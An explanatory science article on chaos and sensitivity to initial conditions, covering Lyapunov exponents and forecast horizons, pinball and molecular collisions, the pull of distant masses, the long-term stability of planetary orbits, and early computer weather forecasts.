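# Sensitivity to initial conditions and how much of the present a distant outcome depends on

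## What sensitivity to initial conditions is and how it is measured

Sensitivity to initial conditions, popularly called the butterfly effect, is the property of a system in which two nearly identical starting states come to differ greatly. Physicists and mathematicians study it in colliding molecules, tumbling moons, planetary orbits and the weather. It explains why some things that obey exact laws are hard to forecast. *Chaos* (Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues, 1986) contrasts eclipses, which astronomers can predict thousands of years ahead, with the weather, which forecasters still describe in probabilities even though the air obeys the laws of physics just as the planets do.

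### States, chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with the laws, determines what the system does next. For a ball on a table, the list has two numbers for position and two for velocity. For the atmosphere, it would have to include the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point. According to lecture notes from the University of Bristol, the central idea of dynamical systems theory is that a scientific law usually gives the rate at which the state changes, dx/dt = f(x), and the behaviour over time has to be worked out from that. A system is deterministic if each starting state has exactly one future. A standard theorem guarantees this when f is smooth enough, and Palmer (2025) takes that theorem as his starting point in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*.

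Deterministic systems can be chaotic. Berry's (2001) definition of chaos, in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, requires that nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast, that they do so over long times, and that the system stay within a restricted region. The last condition excludes cases like two rockets flying apart into empty space, which separate without being chaotic. In a restricted region, trajectories must keep folding back among one another even as they separate. UBC Wiki's *Chaotic Motion* adds that the separation must be typical of the system's states. A pendulum balanced near the top of its circle may fall back or go over depending on a tiny difference in its starting state, but a simple pendulum is not chaotic because only a few special states are this sensitive.

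The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two states grows. If the difference is δ₀ at the start, then after a time t it is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

The Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Saturn's potato-shaped moon Hyperion rotates chaotically, and Berry puts the time constant at about 100 days. Hyperion circles Saturn every 21 days, so its rotation stays fairly predictable for several orbits.

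The exponent is an average because differences grow quickly in some states and slowly in others, and may even shrink for a while. To estimate it, one runs a model twice from almost the same state, notes the factor by which the gap between the runs changes over a short interval, rescales the gap to its original size, and repeats this many times. The exponent is the average of the logarithms of those factors, divided by the interval. If three successive factors are 2, 8 and ½, their product is 8, which is equivalent to doubling in each interval. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, stresses that no one can read the exponent off the equations at a single point, since the local rates vary from place to place and even depend on the choice of coordinates. It has to be calculated from the long-run behaviour of typical trajectories. It also applies only to small differences,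 because once two states are as far apart as any two states the system might visit, the difference between them cannot grow further.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster can measure the present state with an error δ₀ and can tolerate an error Δ in the forecast. The forecast is good until δ₀ e^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The prediction horizon grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks, and this accounts for most of what is discouraging about chaos. A measurement ten times more accurate extends the horizon by (1/λ) ln 10, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times. A measurement a million times more accurate extends it by about 13.8 Lyapunov times. These gains don't depend on how accurate the original measurement was.

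Greater precision extends the prediction horizon much further in regular systems than in chaotic ones. If someone misjudges a clock's speed, the error in its reading grows in proportion to time, so a tenfold better estimate of the speed gives a tenfold longer horizon. This is why eclipse tables can cover such long periods.

Givental illustrates the logarithm with an asteroid. He supposes, for illustration, that an error of 1,000 kilometres in its present position grows in ten years to the distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 10¹¹ metres. The error grows by five powers of ten, so the Lyapunov time is a little under a year. If the initial error were instead 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length, below which physicists doubt that distance has any meaning, it would have to grow by 46 powers of ten, which would take 92 years. Measuring the position 10⁴¹ times more precisely, which no instrument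 could achieve, would therefore extend the prediction horizon only from ten years to 92.

Berry did a similar calculation for Hyperion, asking when the fine detail of its chaotic rotation would become finer than quantum mechanics permits. The range of possible rotations is about 10⁵⁸ times larger than the smallest quantum cell, and 100 days multiplied by ln(10⁵⁸) is only 37 years. He concludes that although chaos magnifies any uncertainty, quantum mechanics would eventually suppress the chaos in an isolated system. Hyperion stays chaotic because sunlight constantly disturbs its quantum state. Berry therefore calls it misleading to say simply that chaos amplifies quantum indeterminacy.

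### A worked example: pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence, worked out the horizon for a simplified game of pinball, which is the number of bounces ahead that anyone can predict. He did this with an argument about AI in mind. In the game, three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off the disks without losing speed.

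Let b be the distance by which the ball's line of approach misses the centre of a disk. If the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, then b = R sin θ. Now take a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side. It strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies db = R cos θ dθ. Because a ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, the bounce turns each path through 2θ, and the two balls leave with an angle of 2dθ between them. They then travel at least a distance L to the next disk, by which point they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

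new gap ≥ (2L/R) × old gap,

since cos θ is never more than 1. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm the factor is 5.

An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², about 244 million, over 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. The horizon formula gives the same answer. The exponent is ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce, and ln(2 cm / 10⁻¹⁰ m) / 1.6 is about 12. Making the initial error ten times smaller extends the horizon by less than a bounce and a half.

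The factor of 5 is a lower bound because it leaves out the distance db that already separated the two balls when they left the disk. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, include this distance in their treatment of colliding billiard balls and find that the separation grows by a factor of 1 + 2l/r per collision, where l is the distance travelled between collisions and r is the radius. With Heninger's numbers, the factor is 6 and the horizon drops to about 11 bounces.

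Heninger also claims that no one could do better even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. For a steel ball, the quantum limit is much finer than that. Givental uses the standard formula for the smallest position uncertainty of a free body of mass m over a time t, √(ħt/2m), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an 80-gram ball in flight for a tenth of a second, this is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Yet this extra precision only raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22. Even 12 is generous for a real machine, because the surfaces of its disks are made of atoms.

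Similar counts occur in very different systems. Givental simulated a point bouncing around a square table, four metres on a side, with a round obstacle of radius one metre in the middle. He then enlarged the obstacle's radius by 10⁻³⁵ metres and ran the simulation again. The two paths had visibly separated by the 30th bounce off the obstacle. For the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS, he estimates that the gravity of passing stars would turn a quantum-sized uncertainty into one as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun after about 30 remote fly-bys, which would take 600 million years. Molecules in the air need around 35 collisions for a comparable amplification, on his cautious assumption that the uncertainty grows tenfold each time, and those collisions take about a hundred-millionth of a second. The number of events is small in each case because it depends on the logarithm of the amplification,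 but the time between events is far shorter in a gas than for a comet.

### More decimals, smaller scales, more distant places

An outcome further in the future generally depends on more of the present, but "more" can mean three things, and a positive Lyapunov exponent implies only one of them.

Depending on more of the present can mean depending on more decimal places of the same quantities. Palmer uses a simple example in which the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary notation, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left, so 0.10110… becomes 0.0110…, then 0.110…. The leading digit shows whether the state is in the lower or upper half of the range, so after 39 steps the original 40th digit determines which half the state is in. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2 per step. This system has no small or remote parts, but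 its later states still depend on later digits of the initial number.

Palmer distinguishes sensitivity to perturbations of small amplitude from sensitivity to perturbations of small scale. A slight error in the average wind over a hundred-kilometre square is a small-amplitude error in a quantity the forecaster already has. An eddy a metre across is a small-scale perturbation. Knowing the average wind to twenty decimal places would not reveal the eddies inside the square, so the list of numbers that describes the state needs separate entries for them. Palmer illustrates this with a second version of the map, in which successive digits stand for smaller and smaller structures and each step moves the next digit to where it matters. A real system can behave this way only if it has motions of many sizes and the small ones can disturb the large ones. If the small ones also grow faster, there may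 be a finite prediction horizon that no amount of precision can extend, a possibility that matters for the weather.

Depending on more of the present can also mean depending on more distant places. Amplification alone can't cause this, because something has to travel from those places to the system. If Heninger's pinball board were in a perfectly isolated box, the error would still grow fivefold with each bounce, but the ball's path would never depend on anything in the next room.

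Travel, for its part, does not require chaos. Pluck a long stretched string and let go. If its initial shape is u₀(x) and waves run along it at speed c, its later shape is

u(x,t) = ½ [u₀(x − ct) + u₀(x + ct)].

The displacement at one point on the string after a time t depends on the initial displacement at two points, each a distance ct away, where c is the wave speed. The region of dependence, the part of the present world whose state can affect a given outcome at a given later time, therefore expands steadily as t increases. But the string's motion stays predictable, because a small change in its initial shape never grows and its Lyapunov exponent is zero.

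What can affect an outcome depends on both how fast differences grow and how fast influences travel. In physics, no influence can travel faster than light. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, therefore includes everything on or inside a measurement's past light cone, the region from which a signal could have arrived in time, among the things that can affect the measurement. When differences in a system both grow and travel, the speed of travel determines how far away a cause can be, and the growth rate determines how small it can be and still affect the outcome.

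### The pull of distant matter

Gravity acts at any distance and cannot be blocked. In *Le Hasard* (1914), the French mathematician Émile Borel argued that moving a very small mass at an enormous distance would change its gravitational pull enough to scramble the paths of gas molecules on Earth within seconds. Later writers usually describe the mass as one gram, moved by one centimetre at the distance of a star. In a 1978 paper, Berry replaced the gram with a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. Givental notes that Berry credited the physicist Boris Chirikov.

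Palmer repeats the calculation in his 2023 paper, for a butterfly in the Andromeda galaxy, and gives enough detail for anyone to check it. The butterfly moves a wing of mass m by a distance Δr, at a distance r from the Earth. This changes the acceleration of an air molecule by

Δa = 2GmΔr / r³,

where G is the gravitational constant. In the time τ before its next collision the molecule shifts sideways by about τ²Δa. Dividing by the molecule's radius R gives the change in the angle at which it bounces. From then on the error grows as in pinball, by a factor of about l/R at each collision, where l is the distance between collisions. Palmer takes a wing of 10⁻⁵ kg moved by a centimetre, a distance of 10²² metres, a nanosecond between collisions, and l/R of about 1,000. The first change of angle is then about 10⁻⁹⁰ radians. Since 1,000³⁰ is 10⁹⁰, the direction of the molecule is completely uncertain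 after about 30 collisions. The molecule's own mass drops out.

For Borel's gram at four light years, the same formula gives an initial change near 10⁻⁷³ and about 25 collisions. Borel's estimate of "seconds" was very cautious, since 25 collisions take a few hundred-millionths of a second.

The sum above overstates the butterfly's effect. A distant butterfly pulls on every molecule in the room almost equally, and a pull that moves them all together changes no collision. Only the difference in pull between two molecules about to collide matters, and this is smaller by a further factor of about l/r, or 10⁻²⁹. Correcting for these 29 powers of ten adds only ten collisions, for a total of 40.

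For the electron, Palmer reports about 50 collisions. His formula gives 45 for an electron that shifts by the width of an atom, and 56 with the correction just described. Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* attributes a figure of 60 to Berry. The differences come from rounding and from details such as how far the electron moves. The estimate is too rough to support anything more exact than Givental's "several dozen". Palmer's 2025 paper gives the figure of 50 for billiard balls, which looks like a slip. A billiard ball travels only a few tens of its own radii between collisions, so its errors grow perhaps thirtyfold each time, and the count should be 60 or more.

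According to Gizmodo, Berry found that after six or seven collisions a billiard ball's path depends on the gravity of the people standing around the table. A rough calculation supports this. The gravity of a 70-kilogram person one metre away moves a ball by about two nanometres in a second, which changes the angle of its next collision by about 10⁻⁷ radians. That error grows thirtyfold with each collision, so it reaches its maximum after about five more. All of this assumes a table without friction, whereas on a real table the balls soon roll to a halt.

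These counts begin when the influence reaches Earth. Gravity travels at the speed of light, so a movement of the wing takes about two and a half million years to disturb the air here.

They also concern only individual molecules, and the temperature and pressure of the room do not change. Plus Magazine makes a similar point about billiards. Nobody can predict where a ball will be after a long time, but the share of its time that it spends in a given part of the table is quite predictable. Sommerer, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, likewise distinguishes how well one can predict a system's exact state from how well one can predict its gross outcome. Palmer does think that the disturbance spreads to larger scales and takes a couple of weeks to alter a large weather pattern. That step depends on how air moves, and the collision count does not establish it.

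### Dependence without usable information

The path of a molecule in Texas depends counterfactually on a butterfly in Andromeda, because the molecule would have gone elsewhere had the butterfly kept still. Usable information is what measuring a detail adds to a forecaster's ability to predict an outcome. But measuring the butterfly would add practically nothing to a forecast of the molecule's path.

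The horizon formula shows how little a forecaster gains by learning exactly what the butterfly did. If the forecaster already knows the directions of all the molecules to one part in a billion, which is unrealistically precise, this knowledge reduces the initial error from 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ and lengthens the horizon by 10⁻⁸¹ of a Lyapunov time. Larger errors from much nearer sources would have ruined the forecast long before the butterfly could matter. The butterfly's position would be worth knowing only to someone who already knew everything else about the gas to ninety decimal places.

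A simpler case shows that the detail need not be small. Suppose a hundred people each toss a coin in secret, and a prize goes to Anna if the number of heads is even and to Ben if it is odd. Turning over any one coin would change the winner. Yet a spectator who has seen 99 of the coins knows no more about the winner than one who has seen none, and learns who won only on seeing the last coin. How much a detail helps a forecaster therefore depends on what the forecaster already knows, even though the outcome depends on that detail in either case.

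The physicist John Bell relied on a similar gap, in a passage that Palmer's 2023 paper discusses. Bell imagined a device that sets an instrument one way or the other according to whether the millionth digit of some input is odd or even. He judged that digit "unlikely to be the vital piece for any distinctively different purpose". In the doubling map, anyone who could read only the 40th digit of the starting state would know which half of the range the state will occupy after 39 steps, but no ruler can measure that digit without first measuring the 39 before it.

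Berry describes what a forecaster knows at the start as a small patch in the space of all possible states. Over time the patch keeps its area, but its boundary lengthens exponentially and it stretches into thin tendrils that spread through the whole space. The forecaster still knows that the state lies somewhere in the tendrils, so strictly speaking, chaos has not destroyed the initial knowledge. But a tendril runs through every region large enough to matter, so the knowledge no longer gives any reason to expect one outcome over another.

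A larger computer does not remove the difficulty of predicting the molecule's direction either. Palmer observes that after a hundred collisions, this direction would depend on the motion of electrons in the computer's own chips, so the program would have to simulate itself running.

Counterfactual dependence is also hard to observe directly. As Bell remarked, the real world is given to us only once, and nobody can rerun it with one wingbeat removed. Researchers can instead run a model twice, from two states that differ in a single detail, or set up several copies of a real system and let them develop separately.

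## The orbits of the planets over millions of years

Astronomers know the laws governing the solar system unusually well and can simulate it repeatedly, changing one detail each time. People have long asked whether the planets will keep their present orbits. Newton suspected that the planets' pulls on one another would slowly disorder the system until it needed "a reformation". In the 1770s Laplace and Lagrange developed a theory in which the orbits change shape and tilt only in slow, regular cycles, and until the 1980s most astronomers took the solar system to be stable.

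Much of the later work concerns eccentricity, which measures how far an orbit departs from a circle. It is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long, thin ellipse. The Earth's eccentricity varies around an average of about 0.03. These variations affect the climate and leave traces in sediments, so geologists use calculated orbits to date rocks.

### A 15-metre error over 100 million years

Jacques Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, describes how he found in 1989 that the orbits of Mercury, Venus, the Earth and Mars are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about five million years. Computers at the time could not follow all the planets directly for long, because Mercury moves so fast that a program has to advance in steps of about half a day. The only realistic calculation of that kind covered 44 centuries. Laskar instead averaged out the planets' motion around their orbits and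 kept only the slow changes in the orbits themselves. The resulting equations had 153,824 terms, but he could advance them 500 years at a time and cover 200 million years in a few hours of computing. Sussman and Wisdom confirmed the Lyapunov time in 1992 with a direct calculation over 100 million years.

Laskar's rule of thumb is that an error d₀ grows tenfold every ten million years, so after T million years it is

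d = d₀ × 10^(T/10).

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years. After 50 million years it is 1,500 kilometres, less than a quarter of the Earth's radius. After 100 million years it is 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

If an error grows tenfold every ten million years, the Lyapunov time is 10/ln 10, or 4.3 million years, which Laskar rounds to five. With exactly five, the 15-metre error would grow by a factor of e²⁰ in 100 million years and reach about 7 million kilometres instead of 150 million, although the forecast fails in either case.

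The 15 metres are best read as an error in the shape of the Earth's orbit, because Laskar's averaged equations describe orbits and do not give a planet's position along its orbit. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ in the Earth's eccentricity moves the orbit's closest point to the Sun by that distance. Such an error can't grow to 150 million kilometres. By the same rule, it becomes as large as the eccentricity itself after about 85 million years, and by then the forecast of the orbit's shape is worthless.

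### 2,501 possible futures

A single calculation that runs past 100 million years shows only one of many possible futures, so in 2009 Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations. Each covered the next five billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant, and included the Moon and the effects of general relativity. The Register (2009) reported that the researchers shifted Mercury's orbit by 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next, so the shifts spanned less than a metre in total. According to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth*, published by the two men's institute, IMCCE, each run took nearly four months, and the project used seven million hours of processor time.

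In about 99% of the runs the planets carried on much as they do now, but in about 1% Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun. Mercury can reach Venus only if its eccentricity exceeds 0.7. Its eccentricity passed 0.5 in 99 runs and 0.6 in 24, and in nearly all of those 24 it went on to pass 0.7. In half of the 24, it passed 0.6 only in the final billion years of the run. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* dates some individual outcomes, including a collision between Mercury and Venus 1.76 billion years from now and a near miss between them, at 6,500 kilometres, after 4.9 billion years.

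Jupiter causes most of the instability in Mercury's orbit. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates around the Sun at 5.58 arcseconds a year, and Jupiter's at about 4.25. If the two rates match, Jupiter's pulls add up and stretch Mercury's orbit. General relativity adds 0.43 arcseconds a year to Mercury's rate, which helps keep the rates apart. Laskar reports that leaving relativity out of the equations raises the chance of a collision within five billion years from 1% to 60%. Long forecasts can be as sensitive to a small term in the equations as to a small error in the starting state.

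The Earth's orbit changed little in most of the runs in which Mercury's orbit became very elongated. In one run, however, Mars's orbit also became elongated, and 3.34 billion years from now Mars passed within 800 kilometres of the Earth. Laskar and Gastineau started 201 further simulations from slightly different states near this event. Mars left the solar system in five of them, and the other 196 ended in a collision within 100 million years. The Earth was involved in 48 of these collisions, 29 with Mars, 18 with Venus and one with Mercury. Only one run in 2,501 produced the near miss, so these counts are a poor guide to how likely the Earth is to be hit.

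A difference of less than a metre in Mercury's starting position thus determined whether it survived. An astronomer who measured that position to the millimetre still could not predict the outcome, because the real solar system contains other bodies that would soon shift the planets by more than the measurement's margin of error.

### Asteroids

Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, has about 1/350 of the mass of Mercury. Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011), in *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, tested whether such small bodies affect the Earth's orbit. They ran pairs of simulations in which the planets' starting positions differed by about 1.5 metres within each pair. One pair left out the gravity of the five main asteroids, and another included it. Without the asteroids, the two runs agreed usefully on the Earth's eccentricity for nearly 70 million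 years. With the asteroids, they did so for about 60 million years.

Both limits are shorter than the tenfold rule implies. The initial difference in eccentricity was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², which by that rule should have taken 103 million years to grow to 0.03. But the error grew much faster than the rule predicts over about the first 40 million years, before the steady tenfold growth began.

Close passes between the asteroids make the planets' orbits harder to predict. Each pass slightly changes the energy of those orbits, and the passes came at different times in the two runs. Ceres has a Lyapunov time of 28,900 years and Vesta one of 14,282 years, so nobody can predict their encounters more than about 400,000 years ahead. Every later encounter adds a new error to the planetary forecast, however well astronomers know where the planets are today.

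Better measurements of the asteroids would hardly help. Paris Observatory concluded that the 60-million-year limit would stay the same even if astronomers knew the positions of Ceres and Vesta to 1.5 millimetres. This is because, by the horizon formula, a ten-thousandfold improvement from 15 metres to 1.5 millimetres adds only about nine Lyapunov times for Ceres, or 270,000 years.

### Passing stars

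About 20 stars pass within a parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun every million years. In *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, Kaib and Raymond (2024) tested whether these stars further shorten the time over which the Earth's orbit can be calculated. They ran sets of 100 simulations backwards from the present, shifting each body by up to two centimetres, and measured how long the spread in the Earth's eccentricity took to reach 10% of its average. It took 77 million years with only the planets and Pluto, 67 million with five asteroids added, and 62 million with passing stars added as well.

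Passing stars affect the Earth's orbit mainly through the giant planets. Kaib and Raymond simulated two nearly identical solar systems and sent a star past one of them, at 7,200 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Ten million years later, the Earth's eccentricity differed between the two by about 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁷ when no star had passed. When they removed Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, the star's effect disappeared. The star disturbs the outer planets, whose wide orbits are easier to perturb, and they in turn disturb the Earth's orbit.

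Kaib and Raymond also examined a known encounter. The Sun-like star HD 7977 passed about 2.8 million years ago, most likely at some 13,200 times the Earth–Sun distance, which is too far to matter. There is a 5% chance that it came within 3,900 times that distance. In that case the horizon shrinks to 58 million years, and some of the possible histories diverge even sooner. This would cast doubt on calculations of the Earth's orbit during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming 56 million years ago. Astronomers reconstruct past orbits by running the equations backwards from today's positions, so leaving out a star introduces a small error at the date of its passage. The error grows as the calculation goes further back, and may become noticeable only tens of millions of years before the star came by.

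Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, repeated the test with a model that included the Moon and the slight flattening of the Sun, which Kaib and Raymond had left out. In 383 of 384 simulations with random passing stars, the results agreed with a star-free reference for more than 56 million years. In the exception, a star passed at 699 times the Earth–Sun distance 1.2 million years ago, but the Gaia satellite's star survey shows no sign of such a star. Even with HD 7977 at the closer distance, the two histories agreed for about 70 million years. When Zeebe and Hernandez removed the Moon and the flattening, the histories diverged much earlier, whether or not the simulation contained stars.

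This is convincing for the past 56 million years, since the early divergence appears even without passing stars. Further back, stars are one disturbance among several. Replacing the reference solution's starting positions with a newer set is enough to make the computed histories diverge after about 66 million years. Adding a body to the model does not always shorten the period over which the orbits can be predicted. The Moon's gravity lengthens it by shifting the timing of a resonance between the inner planets' orbits, which makes the system more stable.

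Over billions of years a star may come close enough to do much more. In Kaib and Raymond (2025), *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, a star's effect depends mainly on

2GM / (vb²),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the star's mass, v its speed and b its distance from the Sun if it flew past in a straight line. Halving the distance makes the effect four times as strong. Some 95,000 stars will pass within a parsec in five billion years, but the strongest single encounter largely determines what the stars do to the planets. Kaib and Raymond simulated 2,000 futures containing an encounter so strong that it has only a 5% chance of happening. About 11.3% of them lost at least one planet, so the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.113, or about 0.56%. They put the chance that the Earth hits another planet or leaves the solar system at 0.22%. Pluto, which earlier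 models without stars always kept, has a 3.9% chance of being lost.

These percentages are provisional. In the comparison runs, the stars had a thousandth of their real mass, and only one run in 1,000 lost a planet. Kaib and Raymond had expected about ten, based on earlier work, and suspect that bad luck and their method of calculation explain the difference. Zeebe and Hernandez add that studies over billions of years usually rely on simplified models, and that nobody yet knows whether fuller ones would give different results.

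The future orbits of the planets also depend on stars that are now far away. At a typical speed of 40 kilometres a second, a star that will pass the Sun in ten million years is now about 1,300 light years away. Stars that will pass in a billion years could now be in quite different parts of the Galaxy.

### What stays predictable

How far ahead an orbit can be predicted depends on its Lyapunov time, the initial error, and the error the forecaster can tolerate. The Earth's eccentricity is predictable for about 12 Lyapunov times, and the position of Ceres for about 14.

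The Lyapunov time also doesn't determine how far apart two orbits can eventually get. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (Batygin and Laughlin, 2008) cites a Lyapunov time of about five million years for the giant planets too. But in simulations without passing stars, the giant planets' orbits slowly turn at rates that change by only about one part in 10,000 to 100,000 over five billion years, or a thousand Lyapunov times. These planets may not even be chaotic. *Are numerical theories irreplaceable?* (2017) describes work by Hayes in which the outer planets were chaotic for some starting positions and regular for others, though all the positions fit the observations. Whether they are chaotic makes little difference to the shapes of their orbits over billions of years.

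The Earth's eccentricity has a cycle of about 405,000 years because the orbits of Venus and Jupiter turn at different rates. Venus's orbit turns about 7.45 arcseconds a year and Jupiter's 4.25, so Venus's gains 3.2 arcseconds a year and takes about 405,000 years to gain a full circle of 1,296,000. Both rates are very steady, so geologists can count this cycle in rocks more than 200 million years old, from long before the earliest time for which anyone can calculate the eccentricity itself. In Kaib and Raymond's 2025 simulations, passing stars typically changed Jupiter's rate by 0.05 arcseconds a year over five billion years, which would alter the length of the cycle by less than 2%.

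Statistical predictions hold over even longer periods. Laskar found that over more than 500 million years the eccentricities of the inner planets spread out like random walks, following a simple probability law. Astronomers can therefore give the odds that Mercury's eccentricity will exceed a given value in three billion years, though they cannot predict the eccentricity itself.

Rocks also hold evidence of past orbits. About every 2.4 million years, the Earth's shorter eccentricity cycle, which lasts roughly 100,000 years, weakens for a while, and sediments can record this. The timing of these weak intervals depends on the orbits of the Earth and Mars and differs between calculated histories. Zeebe and Hernandez point out that the reference history has a weak interval about 72 million years ago, whereas the one with a close pass by HD 7977 does not. A geologist with good enough sediments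 of that age could tell which history was wrong. Calculations alone are reliable back to about 50 million years ago, and geological data have already extended the reference solution to 58 million.

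## How the area a weather forecast depends on grows with its length

A weather forecast for one place depends on the present state of a much larger area, which grows with the length of the forecast. For example, a disturbance over the Pacific can change the weather in Europe within a week. Meteorologists first had to estimate the size of this area in the late 1940s, when they were preparing to forecast by computer.

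### Choosing an area for the first computer forecasts

The meteorologists Jule Charney and Ragnar Fjørtoft and the mathematician John von Neumann made the first computer forecasts in 1950, using the US Army's ENIAC. They predicted 24-hour changes in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, about 5.5 kilometres up. ENIAC had too little memory for the whole globe, so they had to limit each forecast to a rectangular area. Calculating what happens inside a rectangle requires knowing what happens along its edges throughout the forecast, but observations supply only the starting values. Forecasters have to guess the later edge values, and the errors in their guesses spread inwards.

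Charney had proposed a way round this in 1949. If influences in the atmosphere have a top speed, an error at a distant enough edge arrives too late to affect the forecast. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, cite his conclusion that this signal velocity, for large weather patterns, is "not radically different from that of the wind". They therefore needed to run the calculation over an area only somewhat larger than the one they wanted to forecast.

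Their rectangle had 15 by 18 squares, all the same size on the map. The memory limited the number of grid points, so smaller squares would have covered a smaller area. The map stretched low latitudes, and *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) gives the true width of a square as 736 kilometres at the North Pole but 494 at 20°N. The team held the edges at their starting values for all 24 hours, then discarded the results in a strip two squares wide in the west, east and north, and one square wide in the south, where influences travelled more slowly. These strips made up nearly two-fifths of the area. At 45°N two squares measure about 1,260 kilometres, which a signal travelling at 15 metres per second covers in about a day.

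The forecast from 5 January 1949 moved an intense storm over the United States too slowly and distorted it, but those from 30 and 31 January captured several large changes, including a shift in the winds over the North Sea and western Europe. Charney and colleagues blamed the errors mainly on the coarse grid and on treating the atmosphere as a single layer. They also warned that missing observations over the Pacific and Atlantic would make forecasts for western coasts less accurate.

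Lynch reran all four forecasts and compared them with persistence, the assumption that nothing changes. Three predicted the gradients in the pressure pattern clearly better than persistence did, and the fourth did about as well. Persistence, however, had a lower root-mean-square error in three of the four cases. The forecasts had some skill, but they are weak evidence that the rectangle was large enough.

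### Ertel's objection

In 1941 the German meteorologist Hans Ertel argued that no limited area could be large enough for an exact weather forecast. Phillips (1987), in *Development of a Scientific Basis for Weather Prediction*, translates the title of Ertel's paper as "The impossibility of exact weather forecasts based on synoptic pressure charts from limited portions of the earth".

Ertel's argument came from the equations that Charney's team would later use. These follow the vorticity of the air, or how fast it is spinning at each point. From the winds at one moment, a forecaster can calculate how fast moving air is changing the vorticity everywhere. Call this F, in suitable units. The rate at which the pressure height is changing, χ, then has to satisfy

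∇²χ = F,

where ∇²χ measures how χ at a point compares with its average nearby. A stretched rubber sheet obeys the same equation: if someone pushes it at one point, all of it moves. In the same way, χ at any one place depends on F over the entire globe. Ertel also calculated what happens if a forecaster sets χ to zero along the edge of a limited region, as the 1950 team did. The resulting error extended well into the interior.

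Broader errors extend farther from the edge. If the error along a straight edge varies like a wave of length L, its size at a distance d from the edge is e^(−2πd/L) times its original size. After 1,260 kilometres, the width of the discarded strip, an error with a wavelength of 2,000 kilometres has shrunk to 2% of its original size, one of 5,000 kilometres to about 20%, and one of 10,000 kilometres to 45%. Discarding the strips therefore removed small-scale errors but left much of the broad ones.

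Distant places affect χ instantly in these equations, which no real signal does, because the equations simplify the atmosphere. Pressure changes spread through the air partly as fast gravity waves, which travel at about 300 metres per second. Charney had removed these waves because a computer would have needed time steps of 15 minutes or less to follow them. Removing them amounts to treating them as infinitely fast. At their actual speed they would reach the opposite side of the Earth in under 19 hours, so Ertel was nearly right about the real atmosphere too. In the strict counterfactual sense, tomorrow's weather at any place depends on the whole globe. Forecasters needed to know how much of that dependence was large enough to matter.

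### How waves carry influence downstream

Most of the large-scale influence travels in Rossby waves, the broad north–south meanders in the westerly winds of middle latitudes. They exist because the effect of the Earth's rotation on horizontal winds gets stronger towards the poles. Take the simplest case, a wave with no north–south variation in a steady west wind of speed U. If its wavelength is L and k = 2π/L, its frequency is

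ω = Uk − β/k,

where β is the rate at which the rotation effect changes with latitude, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per metre per second at 45°. The individual crests move east at the phase velocity, ω/k = U − β/k². A packet of such waves, which carries the energy, moves at the group velocity, dω/dk = U + β/k².

With a wind of 20 metres per second and a wavelength of 5,000 kilometres, β/k² is about 10 metres per second, so the crests move at 10 metres per second and the packet at 30. The packet moves faster than the crests because new crests keep forming at its eastern end while old ones die away at its western end. A disturbance over the western Atlantic can therefore alter the flow over Europe well before the original low-pressure system arrives.

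According to the 2007 user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a growing cyclone feeds energy into the winds above it, which changes the conditions in which the next cyclone downstream develops. If a forecast gets the first cyclone wrong, it is likely to get the next one wrong too, which the guide compares to falling dominoes.

Charney looked for the largest possible group velocity of any Rossby wave. The longest waves are the fastest, and according to Phillips the formula allows them to carry influence westwards at 175 degrees of longitude a day, or about 160 metres per second at 45° latitude. Because no wave can be longer than the distance around the Earth, Charney could cut the figure to 28 degrees a day. He found no similar argument for north–south travel, where the limit stayed at about 30 degrees of latitude, or 3,300 kilometres, a day.

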